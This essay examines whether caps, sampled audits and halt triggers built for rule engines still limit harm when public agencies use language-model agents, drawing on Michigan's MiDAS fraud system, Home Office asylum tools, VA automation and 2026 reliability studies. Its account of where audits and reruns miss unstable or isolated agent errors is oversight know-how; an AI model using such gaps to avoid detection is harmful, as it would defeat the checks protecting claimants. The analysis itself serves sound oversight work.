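# Whether caps, audits and halt triggers built for rule engines work for language-model agents in public agencies

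## Rule engines, language-model agents and the controls that limit errors

Public agencies decide who gets unemployment pay, a disability pension or a visa. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that American agencies settle more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. Software has done part of this work for decades, and its main danger is the scale of its errors. A program that misapplies a rule gets every such case in the state wrong, and can do so overnight, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rule affects only the cases they handle.

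Agencies can contain that danger by capping how many decisions the program makes, auditing a random sample of them, and setting conditions that stop the program. These controls suit software that follows fixed rules. Since 2024, agencies have also been handing parts of casework to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models make mistakes in a different pattern, so whether the old controls still work depends on whether the assumptions that were safe for rule-based software also hold for them.

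### One claim, decided two ways

A rule engine is software that decides cases by applying rules written in advance, and it gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. Suppose a rule denies unemployment benefit to anyone who quit a job, unless they quit to care for a sick relative. If the claimant enters "quit" as the reason the job ended, the program checks a tick-box for caring duties. It pays if the box is ticked and refuses if it is empty. The program therefore refuses everyone who enters "quit" and overlooks the box. It refuses even a claimant who writes in the comments that her mother had a stroke, because no rule refers to the comments.

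A good human adjudicator would follow up on the comment. Magesh and colleagues write that pursuing such offhand remarks, through rounds of questions to the claimant and the former employer, can take weeks.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools and records so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. Given the same claim, an agent could read the comment and the employer's letter, search the policy manual for the passage on family care, and draft a question about who else could have looked after the mother. With wider permissions, it could also enter the decision in the case system and send the notice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber-security agencies from four other countries, lists the parts of such a system: the model, external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow.

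The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. In a Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues had language models suggest topics and draft questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Those models had much less power than a system that refuses claims. The cyber-security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and refusing someone's income is hard to class as one. An agent may well pick up a claimant's stroke that a rule engine cannot take into account, but it may also get the claim wrong in a way that does not come from any written rule.

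### Blast radius, and how to shrink it

The blast radius of an error is how many people or cases it affects, and how badly, before someone stops it. The number affected is roughly the number of decisions per day, times the share of them that the error spoils, times the days until someone steps in. A system that makes 500 decisions a day and gets 4 percent of them wrong makes 2,000 wrong decisions in 100 days.

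A volume cap is a fixed limit on how many decisions or actions a system may take in a period. A cap of 100 decisions a day would reduce the 2,000 to 400. The great advantage of a cap is that it works even if nobody suspects an error. However, it does not fix anything, so the system continues to make wrong decisions at a slower rate.

In a sampled audit, an agency checks a random selection of decisions to find errors or estimate how common they are. This shortens the time a fault goes unnoticed. If auditors find the fault on day 20 and managers act at once, the uncapped system has made 400 wrong decisions instead of 2,000. Managers have to act because the audit does not stop the system.

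A halt trigger, or circuit breaker, stops the system when a condition set in advance is met, such as refusals reaching twice their usual rate or more than a third of appeals succeeding. It also shortens the time before errors are stopped, and nobody has to argue for turning off a system that managers like. However, it responds only to problems that affect what someone thought to measure.

Agencies need to limit the severity of errors separately from their number. A mistaken letter that the agency withdraws within a week and a mistaken debt that it takes out of someone's wages for two years each count as one case. An agency can reduce severity by leaving time between a decision and its consequences, so that a halt can stop the process before any money is taken.

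### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a rule engine used, among other things, to find benefit fraud. The fullest account of how it worked is in the December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

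MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the program spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and drew benefits in March would appear to have earned wages in March. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, pointed to a notice that listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 in every week of a quarter.

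When the program found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and listed eight possible reasons why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. The program then followed "logic trees", chains of if-then steps. It found fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 by post. It also found fraud if the claimant chose answer 1 ("I needed the money"), or answers 6 or 7, which said that someone else had reported or filed for the claimant, even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive. Michigan law makes intent part of the definition of fraud, but nothing in the program could establish intent. Many people never saw the questions because the program went back over six years of claims and sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, or to postal addresses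 from which earlier letters had been returned.

The agency demanded the benefits back with 1 percent interest a month, plus a penalty of twice the sum for a first finding under $500 and four times the sum otherwise. In an example from Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a person who had drawn $10,000 got a bill for that amount plus a $40,000 penalty. Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, had clients facing bills as high as $100,000. If people did not pay, the agency seized their tax refunds and then part of their wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) also reports foreclosures and bankruptcies.

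Reviews differ on how many people the agency wrongly accused. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes the earliest, in which the state checked some of 53,633 flagged cases and found 93 percent of the findings it examined to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this check covered 22,427 cases and put the number of wrongly accused people at 20,000 or more. Magesh and colleagues still use the figure of more than 20,000.

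That figure is a minimum. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the results. The program had resolved 40,195 of the cases on its own, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of those, or about 34,000. Carr and Kohl both put the number of people at roughly 40,000. According to the agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received money in error without meaning to cheat. Many of the accused therefore owed some money, but not five times what they had received in error.

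The other 22,589 cases had gone to an investigator, and reviewers still reversed 44 percent of them. Adding a person is the usual remedy for bad automation, but it helped less here than one might hope. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff could make the fraud decision themselves but based it on the same logic trees. That is a likely reason their involvement didn't help more.

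### What could have caught it, and when

Outside pressure ended the scheme. Claimants sued in April 2015, and in August, 22 months after launch, the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. A cap, an audit or a halt trigger could each have limited the damage sooner.

A halt trigger based on the number of fraud findings would probably have tripped first. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the number of people under suspicion rose fivefold soon after launch, so even a crude rule such as "stop if findings double" would have tripped within the first months. Penalty income was a slower signal, rising from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Appeals were slower still, because claimants first had to learn of the finding and then wait for a hearing, but the results were a clear warning. State auditors found that judges upheld the agency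 in only 8 percent of fraud cases, against 21 percent of other cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The backlog of appeals peaked above 26,000 in April 2015.

The agency saw early on that fraud findings had risen fivefold. Charette writes that it counted the extra findings as a success and defended the system against internal warnings. A contractor had recommended automation because, in its words, "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", and managers who wanted more findings took the rise as a sign that the system was working. This is the best argument for setting a halt trigger before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend.

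A sampled audit would have taken a little longer, but its results would have been harder to dispute. Magesh and colleagues explain that federal and state teams already check a random sample of unemployment eligibility decisions every quarter. On that timetable, a check of fraud findings would have been due around the start of 2014. A small sample would have been enough, because with 85 percent of the computer's findings wrong, the chance that five random ones would all be correct is about 1 in 13,000. But the auditors would have had to look for evidence of intent. If they had checked only that the program had followed its logic tree, they would have passed nearly every finding.

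A volume cap would not have detected any errors, but it would have spared many people from them. The program made 40,195 decisions on its own, about 1,800 a month. A cap of 300 a month would have limited the total to 6,600 by August 2015. At the same error rate, about 5,600 of those would have been wrong.

Even a late halt would have saved people money, because the agency often collected long after the finding. It collected from the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, as published by FindLaw, months or years later. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, then declared its own findings "null and void" in September. The court let him and others sue the state for damages, and in 2024 about 3,000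 people won a $20 million settlement, by Carr's account. Australia's Robodebt scheme had gone wrong in a similar way by then.

### Four assumptions about a rule engine

The reasoning above leans on properties of rule engines that are so dependable that people rarely bother to state them.

A rule engine gives the same output for the same input. An auditor who reruns a refused claim sees the decision the claimant got, and a test case that passes today will pass tomorrow.

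A fault in a rule engine also affects every case that matches it. When examiners reviewed the Michigan findings, they overturned every one that rested on a failure to reply. Such a fault spreads widely, but it is easy to find in a small sample, and a database search can then list the people it affected. However, cases handled by the same system do not always share the same fault. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to treat the 67,740 people whose cases had passed through MiDAS as a single class, partly because the system had several faults that affected different people. Some got confusing notices, others got no notice, and only some had their wages spread across the quarter.

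The controls also assume that a person with access can find the fault by reading the code. A programmer can find an instruction such as "Answers 1, 6 and 7 mean fraud", delete it and test the system, so after a halt the agency can tell when it is safe to start again. Outsiders may not have that access. More than two years after the switch-off, Charette was still complaining that the agency would not explain exactly why MiDAS had failed.

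Finally, a rule engine gives the same answer to the same facts until someone edits its rules. An audit from January therefore still describes the program in June if the rules haven't changed, and an agency can time its checks to follow each new version. The input data may still get worse, as Michigan's address lists did.

### Shared or isolated, repeatable or unstable

Two distinctions help identify where a language-model agent departs from this picture. The first is between errors that are shared across cases and errors that are isolated. A shared error affects every case with a certain feature, because all of those cases pass through the same fault. An isolated error has no known feature linking it to errors in other cases, though it may turn out to be shared if someone later finds such a feature.

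The other distinction concerns what happens when the same case goes through the system again. A repeatable error recurs on every run, while an unstable error appears in some runs and not in others. The invented rule about quitting to care for a relative can go wrong in all four combinations:

| | Repeatable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | The program refuses everyone who leaves the caring box empty. | An agent misses the caring exception in about one run in three whenever the comments are in Spanish. |
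| **Isolated** | A clerk mistypes one claimant's reason for leaving, and every run refuses the claim. | An agent confuses the mother with the employer in one letter, and reads the letter correctly on the next run. |

Rule engines make repeatable errors, and the ones that do mass harm are shared across many cases. A language-model agent's errors can be shared or isolated, and either kind can be repeatable or unstable. The controls work less well when errors are isolated or unstable. If an error is isolated, finding one victim doesn't help find the next. If it is unstable, an auditor can run the claim again, get the right answer and close the file on someone who received the wrong one.

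## What agencies have handed to language models since 2024

An agency can have a language model summarise, search or draft while an official decides the case. It can also let the model recommend an outcome for an official to accept or reject, or let it decide the case and take the steps that follow, such as sending the notice. Agencies have published a good deal about models that summarise and search, but very little about models that recommend. There is no published evidence of a language model refusing or closing claims on its own in any of the programs below. The only system covered here that decides cases with no human involved is a rule engine.

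| Work | Technology | Who decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| UK asylum: summarising interviews, searching policy | Language model | A caseworker |
| New Hampshire unemployment: taking in new claims | Language model | The tool only helps collect information |
| Florida food aid: checking eligibility | Described only as "AI"; in the 2027 budget | Not stated |
| Energy aid, run with the vendor Promise | Language model plus fixed calculations | The model recommends and a reviewer validates, by the vendor's account |
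| US veterans' disability claims: gathering evidence | Automation, type not established | A claims processor |
| US benefits for veterans' survivors | Rule engine | The software, if it grants the claim; otherwise staff |

### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The fullest record comes from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers read interview transcripts that can run past 50 pages and look up the department's guidance on the claimant's country. In 2024 the department piloted a language-model tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the country guidance. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots.

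The summary tool ran for eight weeks in May and June and another eight in September and October. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without it in each phase. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. From October to December, 50 caseworkers used policy search on 270 cases, and 30 others handled 214 cases without it.

Caseworkers who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average. The department reports this as a 32 percent saving, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Policy search saved 37 minutes a case. Staff logged these times themselves, in units that the department picked because they were available.

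Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Even after this screening, 23 percent of surveyed users said they were not fully confident in what they read, though only 26 people answered, so this was about six caseworkers. Some users also complained that the summaries lacked references to the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

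To check whether the tools harmed decisions, reviewers took a dip-sample, a spot check of finished decisions, from the groups with and without each tool. Similar shares passed, and the reviewers blamed none of the failures on the summaries. The department concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decisions. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already approved, but the pilot could not show what caseworkers do with bad summaries, because the specialists had removed them.

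### What checking remained after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had access to a policy search tool from July 2025, and a summary tool went live on April 27, 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies GPT-4o as the model behind both tools. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so current models may have different failure rates.

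The day after the launch, the minister responsible, Alex Norris, answered a parliamentary question about how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. His reply, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), does not mention checking summaries before caseworkers use them. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. The department's ordinary quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. Specialists were still testing policy search, and the department was setting up similar testing for summaries. These measures may eventually catch a faulty summary, but only after it has reached a caseworker.

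Freedom-of-information requests revealed the results of the specialists' later checks. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22 percent. They then rechecked 56 that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30, or 15 percent of the original 203. The inbox had received seven reports in four months.

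Open Rights Group compares the 22 and 15 percent with the pilot's 9 percent and concludes that the error rate has risen, but the comparison is weak because the standard changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information alone. In the live checks, Illingworth explains, a summary fails if it is no use for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Leaving out the most important facts lowers a separate relevance score, which cannot cause a summary to fail. The new test is therefore looser about omissions and may be stricter about usefulness, so the figures don't show whether the tool has got worse. About one in seven of the summaries that specialists looked at failed twice, and caseworkers now receive most summaries without any such check.

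The exact share of summaries that the specialists see is uncertain because the department has not disclosed how many the tool produced. Open Rights Group's figure of 0.3 percent instead divides the 203 by the roughly 70,000 cases handled between April and July. If the tool summarised only a tenth of those cases, the share would be about 3 percent.

Policy search now gets less scrutiny than that. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that specialist testing of the tool had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Norris told Parliament that the department logs every question staff put to the tool, so it could still review past use.

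According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a department spokesperson defended the tools to WIRED by saying that trained staff make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that the department monitors them regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Those evaluations are overdue. When an MP asked for error rates in April 2026, Norris gave figures from the 2024 pilot, although policy search had been in general use for nine months by then.

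Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the generated text against its source. This doesn't contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules demand, without comparing it with the summary. Illingworth goes further and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, since the 23 minutes saved came from transcript review. That is too strong, because a good overview can make a long document quicker to read with the same care, and some pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office did not measure how carefully anyone read, so caseworkers may still be relying on the summary in place of the transcript. The claimant is best placed to notice a missing fact, but Norris confirmed that the department does not tell claimants about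 the tools.

Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. In a survey of 252 decision makers in the independent borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 84 percent said that senior managers prioritised quantity. Tuckett found that the effectiveness and reliability of policy search "varied". Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with those instances. This sort of delegation is hard to control because an agency cannot cap or sample a tool that it doesn't know its staff are using.

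### Food aid, Medicaid and unemployment claims in American states

American states have mostly started with the applicant's side. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes three kinds of project. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini, a language model, to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Florida's lawmakers put money in the 2027 budget for an AI system to check eligibility for food aid, but Axios does not specify the technology or who would make the final decision.

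The Florida project deserves the most attention because an eligibility check is much closer to a decision than an intake form is. The Colorado unemployment trial also stopped well short of deciding claims. Chatbots can do harm without deciding anything. If one wrongly tells a mother that she earns too much for Medicaid, she may never apply, and the agency will have no refused claim to audit.

States are likely to delegate more. Medicaid and food aid will bring in stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks next year, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI, according to a policy analyst who spoke to Axios. Critics point to problems with earlier software. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that the state had used it for more than a year and a half before anyone on staff could explain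 how it worked. That algorithm was not a language model, so the case is weak evidence of how often a language model would be wrong, but it shows the risk of agencies buying systems they do not understand.

### The nearest thing to an agent that decides

The strongest lead on an agent that makes eligibility decisions comes from its vendor, Promise, which works with agencies and utilities. *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster* (Rachapudi and Knospe), written by two Promise employees, describes an agent that handles applications for help with heating and electricity bills. It reads income documents, applies the program's rules and produces a "structured determination" in under two minutes, compared with five to ten for a human reviewer. Ordinary code does the arithmetic. The employees say the agent sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month.

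Rachapudi and Knospe do not make clear whether the agent itself decides cases. They write of determinations, but also of "recommending approvals". They say the agent processes simple cases immediately "with human reviewer validation" and sends complex and borderline ones to a person for full review. The most natural reading is that the agent recommends and a person signs off. They do not describe the agent refusing anyone.

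The seller puts the agent's precision above 96 percent, against about 90 percent for human reviewers. Precision usually means the share of positive results that are correct, which here is the share of approvals that should have been approved. Wrongly failing to approve a family would not lower it. The seller names no agency and does not describe how the reviews worked, so the figure is little more than a reason to look for an agency's own records.

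The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that no agency lets a language model decide alone, because an agency could do so without the public knowing. Neither Home Office tool appears on the British government's public register of algorithms, though one has been in use since July 2025.

### The dispute over veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated more of its casework than its officials' statements suggest. At an April 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked whether software might deny veterans' claims. "The automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim," an official named Devlin replied, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The department's main tool for disability claims, Automated Decision Support, speeds up evidence gathering. A former director of benefits automation told The War Horse,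 a news outlet that covers the military, that the tool does not make the final decision on a veteran's rating.

The same month, however, the department's inspector general (VA OIG) published *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), which examines software that does make decisions. The software handles claims for payments to the families of veterans whose deaths were linked to their service. It extracts data from scanned documents and applies predefined rules. If a claim meets every rule, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and write to the family with no human involvement. It passes all other claims to staff, so Devlin was right that it doesn't deny any. A 2022 law had told the department to plan on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", but the plan the department gave Congress did not disclose that this system was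 end-to-end.

VA OIG reviewed 160 decisions and estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 grants in the year to August 2024 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Most of the families did qualify, but at least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. The most common defects were ones that a rule engine repeats in case after case, such as listing the death certificate as the only evidence. An analyst had reported that defect in April 2020. The department closed the report the same month without changing anything, and the defect still appeared in the decisions that VA OIG reviewed more than three years later.

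Staff complaints about errors concern a different part of the work. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that a congresswoman had relayed similar complaints in July. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes a man whom the department let go after his data showed a tool was hurting claims. Calling these tools "automated" or "AI" does not show that any of them is a language model. The department's automation predates chatbots. It introduced a system for blood-pressure claims in December 2021, and Fox News reported that the inspector general found wrong decisions in more than a quarter of 60 claims the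 system had processed.

Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, instead blames the rush to clear claims. Both explanations could be true of the same error, since a hurried processor might accept a wrong date from the tool that she would otherwise have caught. To separate them, the department would have to compare claims handled with and without the tool under the same workload. Until someone does that, the veterans' dispute is good evidence that automated casework can go wrong under pressure, but poor evidence about language models.

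### Fewer checks as volume grew

The Home Office checked every summary in its pilot, which made sense for a few hundred cases, but it could hardly have done so across the whole asylum system. A summary saves a caseworker 23 minutes, and that saving is lost if a specialist spends longer than that comparing it with a 50-page transcript. Any agency that buys a summariser to save staff time should therefore expect pressure to stop checking its output.

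That makes the ordinary audit of decisions more important, but the Home Office had already cut it back. Tuckett reports that the department lowered its target for routine checks from 3.5 percent of decisions to 2 percent, while adding a 2 percent sample of interviews. The cut came before the summaries went live, so the language models didn't cause it. But Norris relied on that audit when he listed the safeguards, and it was already finding many human errors. In the year to October 2025, reviewers rated only 54 percent of sampled decisions satisfactory by the inspectors' count, or 62 percent by the department's, against a target of 75 percent. With so many poor decisions already in the sample, a few more caused by bad summaries would be easy to miss.

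At the VA, automated decisions got a less demanding review than manual ones. For automated decisions on survivors' claims, reviewers used a separate checklist to check whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. The checklist did not cover all the legal requirements for the letters, where most of the defects were. A Michigan audit confined to the logic trees would have had a similar gap. By July 2026 the VA had revised the checklist to its inspector general's satisfaction, but the inspector general still listed the recommendation to fix the automation itself as open.

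In the energy-aid program, Promise's agent took over the first reading of each application, and reviewers began checking the agent's results instead of working through cases themselves. Rachapudi and Knospe present this as a better use of people's attention, and for complex cases it may well be. They do not say how long a reviewer spends on a routine approval or whether the reviewer opens the documents.

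## How the errors of language models differ from those of rule engines

A rule engine repeats the same few faults, so a reviewer who checks its results can learn what to look for. A language model's mistakes seem more varied. It may misread a date in one case and miss an exception in another. Research from 2026 found that agents give different answers to the same case from one run to the next, but that some of their errors recur on every run. Errors that appear only on some runs can still be concentrated in one group of people.

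### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by steadily heading for the wrong answer or by behaving erratically. Their worry was that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, but their method suits casework too. It splits a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around their average when it answers the same question many times.

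Suppose an agency ought to pay a claim, a payment counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the model pays in a share p of runs. The average answer is then p, so the bias is 1 − p, and the variance is p(1 − p). The squared bias plus the variance is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which equals 1 − p, the share of runs in which the model wrongly refuses. Variance makes up a share p of that total. So if the model pays in two runs out of three, it is wrong a third of the time, and two thirds of that error is variance. If it refuses on every run, none of the error is variance.

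Hägele and colleagues mainly measure the share of error that comes from variance. They add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and ran each question at least 30 times without changing the model. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

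The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the software repairs, the share also rose with the number of actions a model took. Long reasoning is often a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the runs on each question with the shorter half. The longer runs still had a higher variance share, although their accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the variance share stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Combining several answers to the same question reduced the variance share.

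An agent that reads a file, searches the policy manual and drafts a decision takes many more steps than a model answering one question, so its errors are likely to vary more from run to run. This is extrapolated from tests on science questions and code, using models that several newer generations have since replaced, so an agency should treat it as a reason to run its own cases repeatedly. The variance share, the part of a model's error that comes from this variation, also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. If a model stops making its repeatable errors but keeps a few occasional slips, its variance share rises even though it makes fewer mistakes.

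### Running the same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency by running each task five times. They took p as the share of runs that succeeded and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and its score gets closer to 0 as the split between successes and failures becomes more even.

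One of their illustrations is a customer-service agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. If the customer is owed the refund, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. If the customer isn't owed it, p is 0.4 and the score is still 0.04, because the formula measures agreement between runs regardless of which answer is right. A split of four to one scores 0.36. The formula can also be written as 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it uses the same variance as the measure used by Hägele and colleagues. It compares that variance with its largest possible value, one quarter, while Hägele and colleagues compare it with the model's error.

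Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were airline customer service, such as refunds and changed bookings, and general research on the web and in files. Consistency remained low across all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

The group also publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* give these results on the airline tasks:

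| Model and release date | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 |

These scores fit three runs per task better than five. If each task was run three times, results varied between runs on 7 of the 26 airline tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, 6 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for GPT-5.5. Accuracy nearly quadrupled in two years, but the number of tasks with varying results hardly fell. With so few tasks the exact counts mean little, but the pattern is similar on the research tasks. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent that solves 20 percent of them and has a consistency of 0.72, largely because it fails repeatedly on the same tasks. Another agent solves 71.5 percent and has a consistency of 0.70.

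Developers can make a model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever a model allowed that, and the results still varied. They point to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests a server is handling. An agency therefore can't count on a setting to restore the repeatability it had with a rule engine, and two claimants with the same circumstances could get opposite decisions.

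They may also describe those circumstances in different words, which can change what an agent decides. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions the way real users type, with typos and abbreviations. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on airline tasks, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on open-ended research tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the airline agent having only a few valid actions to choose from, so that a slight misreading does less damage. If they are right, rewording should affect an agent that picks from a short list of outcomes less than one that plans its own investigation.

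Agents also varied the order of their steps more than the kinds of steps they took. Two runs can reach the same decision by taking steps in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to find the step where a bad decision went wrong.

### The same variance with different victims

Both measures compare runs of the same case, so they don't show whether the people who get wrong decisions have anything in common. In a hypothetical example, three agents each handle 1,000 claims that the agency should pay, and each wrongly refuses about 100.

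| How the agent goes wrong | Share of its error from variance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses the same 100 claims on every run. | 0% | 1.00 |
| It refuses every claim in one run out of ten. | 90% | 0.64 |
| It refuses 300 claims with comments in Spanish in one run out of three, and never refuses the others. | 67% | 0.73 |

The agent that struggles with Spanish errs mostly through variance, but everyone it wrongly refused had written in Spanish. An auditor who noticed the language could list the 300 claims at risk. Rerunning a refused claim would help much less, because each rerun gives the right answer two times out of three, and five reruns all give the right answer 13 percent of the time.

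Consistent failure can also mislead, because it doesn't show that the cases share a cause. The 100 claims that fail on every run might all have the same empty box, or they might have nothing in common except the result. Hägele and colleagues are right that models often fail erratically, but those failures could still be related. Someone has to compare the cases with one another to find out.

### Seven applicants refused in all 70 reruns

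*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found errors much more like those of a rule engine. The study tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, where one exception cancels another. For example, a rule might deny unemployment benefits to anyone who quit, except those who left to care for a relative, but that exception would not apply if somebody else could have provided the care.

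One of their hardest tests used an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, but they lose the exemption on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In logical form, an applicant meets the requirement if the following is true:

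A or (B and not C) or D

Here A means having the hours and the licence, B means being 60 or over, C means an orbital mission, and D means having 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but satisfies D, so she qualifies.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 applicants correctly and wrongly refused the other seven. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven cases through the model ten times, and it refused the applicant in all 70 runs. If the model had the same chance of judging each of the seven correctly, that chance would be below 4.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The evidence for any one applicant is weaker, because ten wrong refusals in a row rule out only a chance above about 26 percent.

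Simpson and colleagues describe five of the failures, four of which involve an applicant with 1,000 hours or more. They suggest that the model treated the exemption for those hours as if it depended on age, which would explain why it refused the 59-year-old. Running each case three times and taking the majority answer, a common remedy for erratic models, would have produced the same refusals. This is the kind of shared, repeatable error that did the damage in Michigan, but nobody could find this one by reading code.

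The test can't show how common such errors are in real casework, because the law was invented and the researchers wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing what models got wrong. The leading models they tested made no mistakes on two real requirements for British citizenship, the ones on English and knowledge of life in the UK. GPT-5.4 also got all 68 spacecraft cases right in March, so only some models made these errors.

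The researchers also have a commercial interest. All three work for Aethis, whose product uses a deterministic engine to apply the rules and so competes with language models that decide cases directly. They disclose this, and they have published their cases and results so that others can check them.

### A repair that created 20 new errors

A language model has no faulty rule to edit, so the nearest equivalent is to rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every case. Simpson and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.6, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. The advice was correct and addressed the exact mistake the model was making.

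Advising the model to take exemptions seriously reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four, but it also led the model to grant exemptions that did not apply. Wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and correct decisions fell from 61 to 44. The model approved people with 499 flight hours where the law required 500, people whose medical certificates had expired, and people on orbital missions who had lost their age exemption.

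A repeat of the test again produced four wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful approvals, but some of the applicants were different. With the old prompt, the same seven applicants had received wrong decisions each time.

The researchers tried this repair with only one new prompt, and other approaches may work better. GPT-5.4 lost only one applicant under the same instructions. By July 2026 the researchers had not yet tested the three other kinds of prompt they had planned. Even so, the result suggests that agencies should test a repair on more than the errors it was meant to fix. An agency that reran only the known wrongful refusals would probably have seen an improvement and adopted the new prompt. It would have missed the 20 wrongful approvals, which can also harm claimants because an agency may later demand the money back.

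### One model name, two sets of answers

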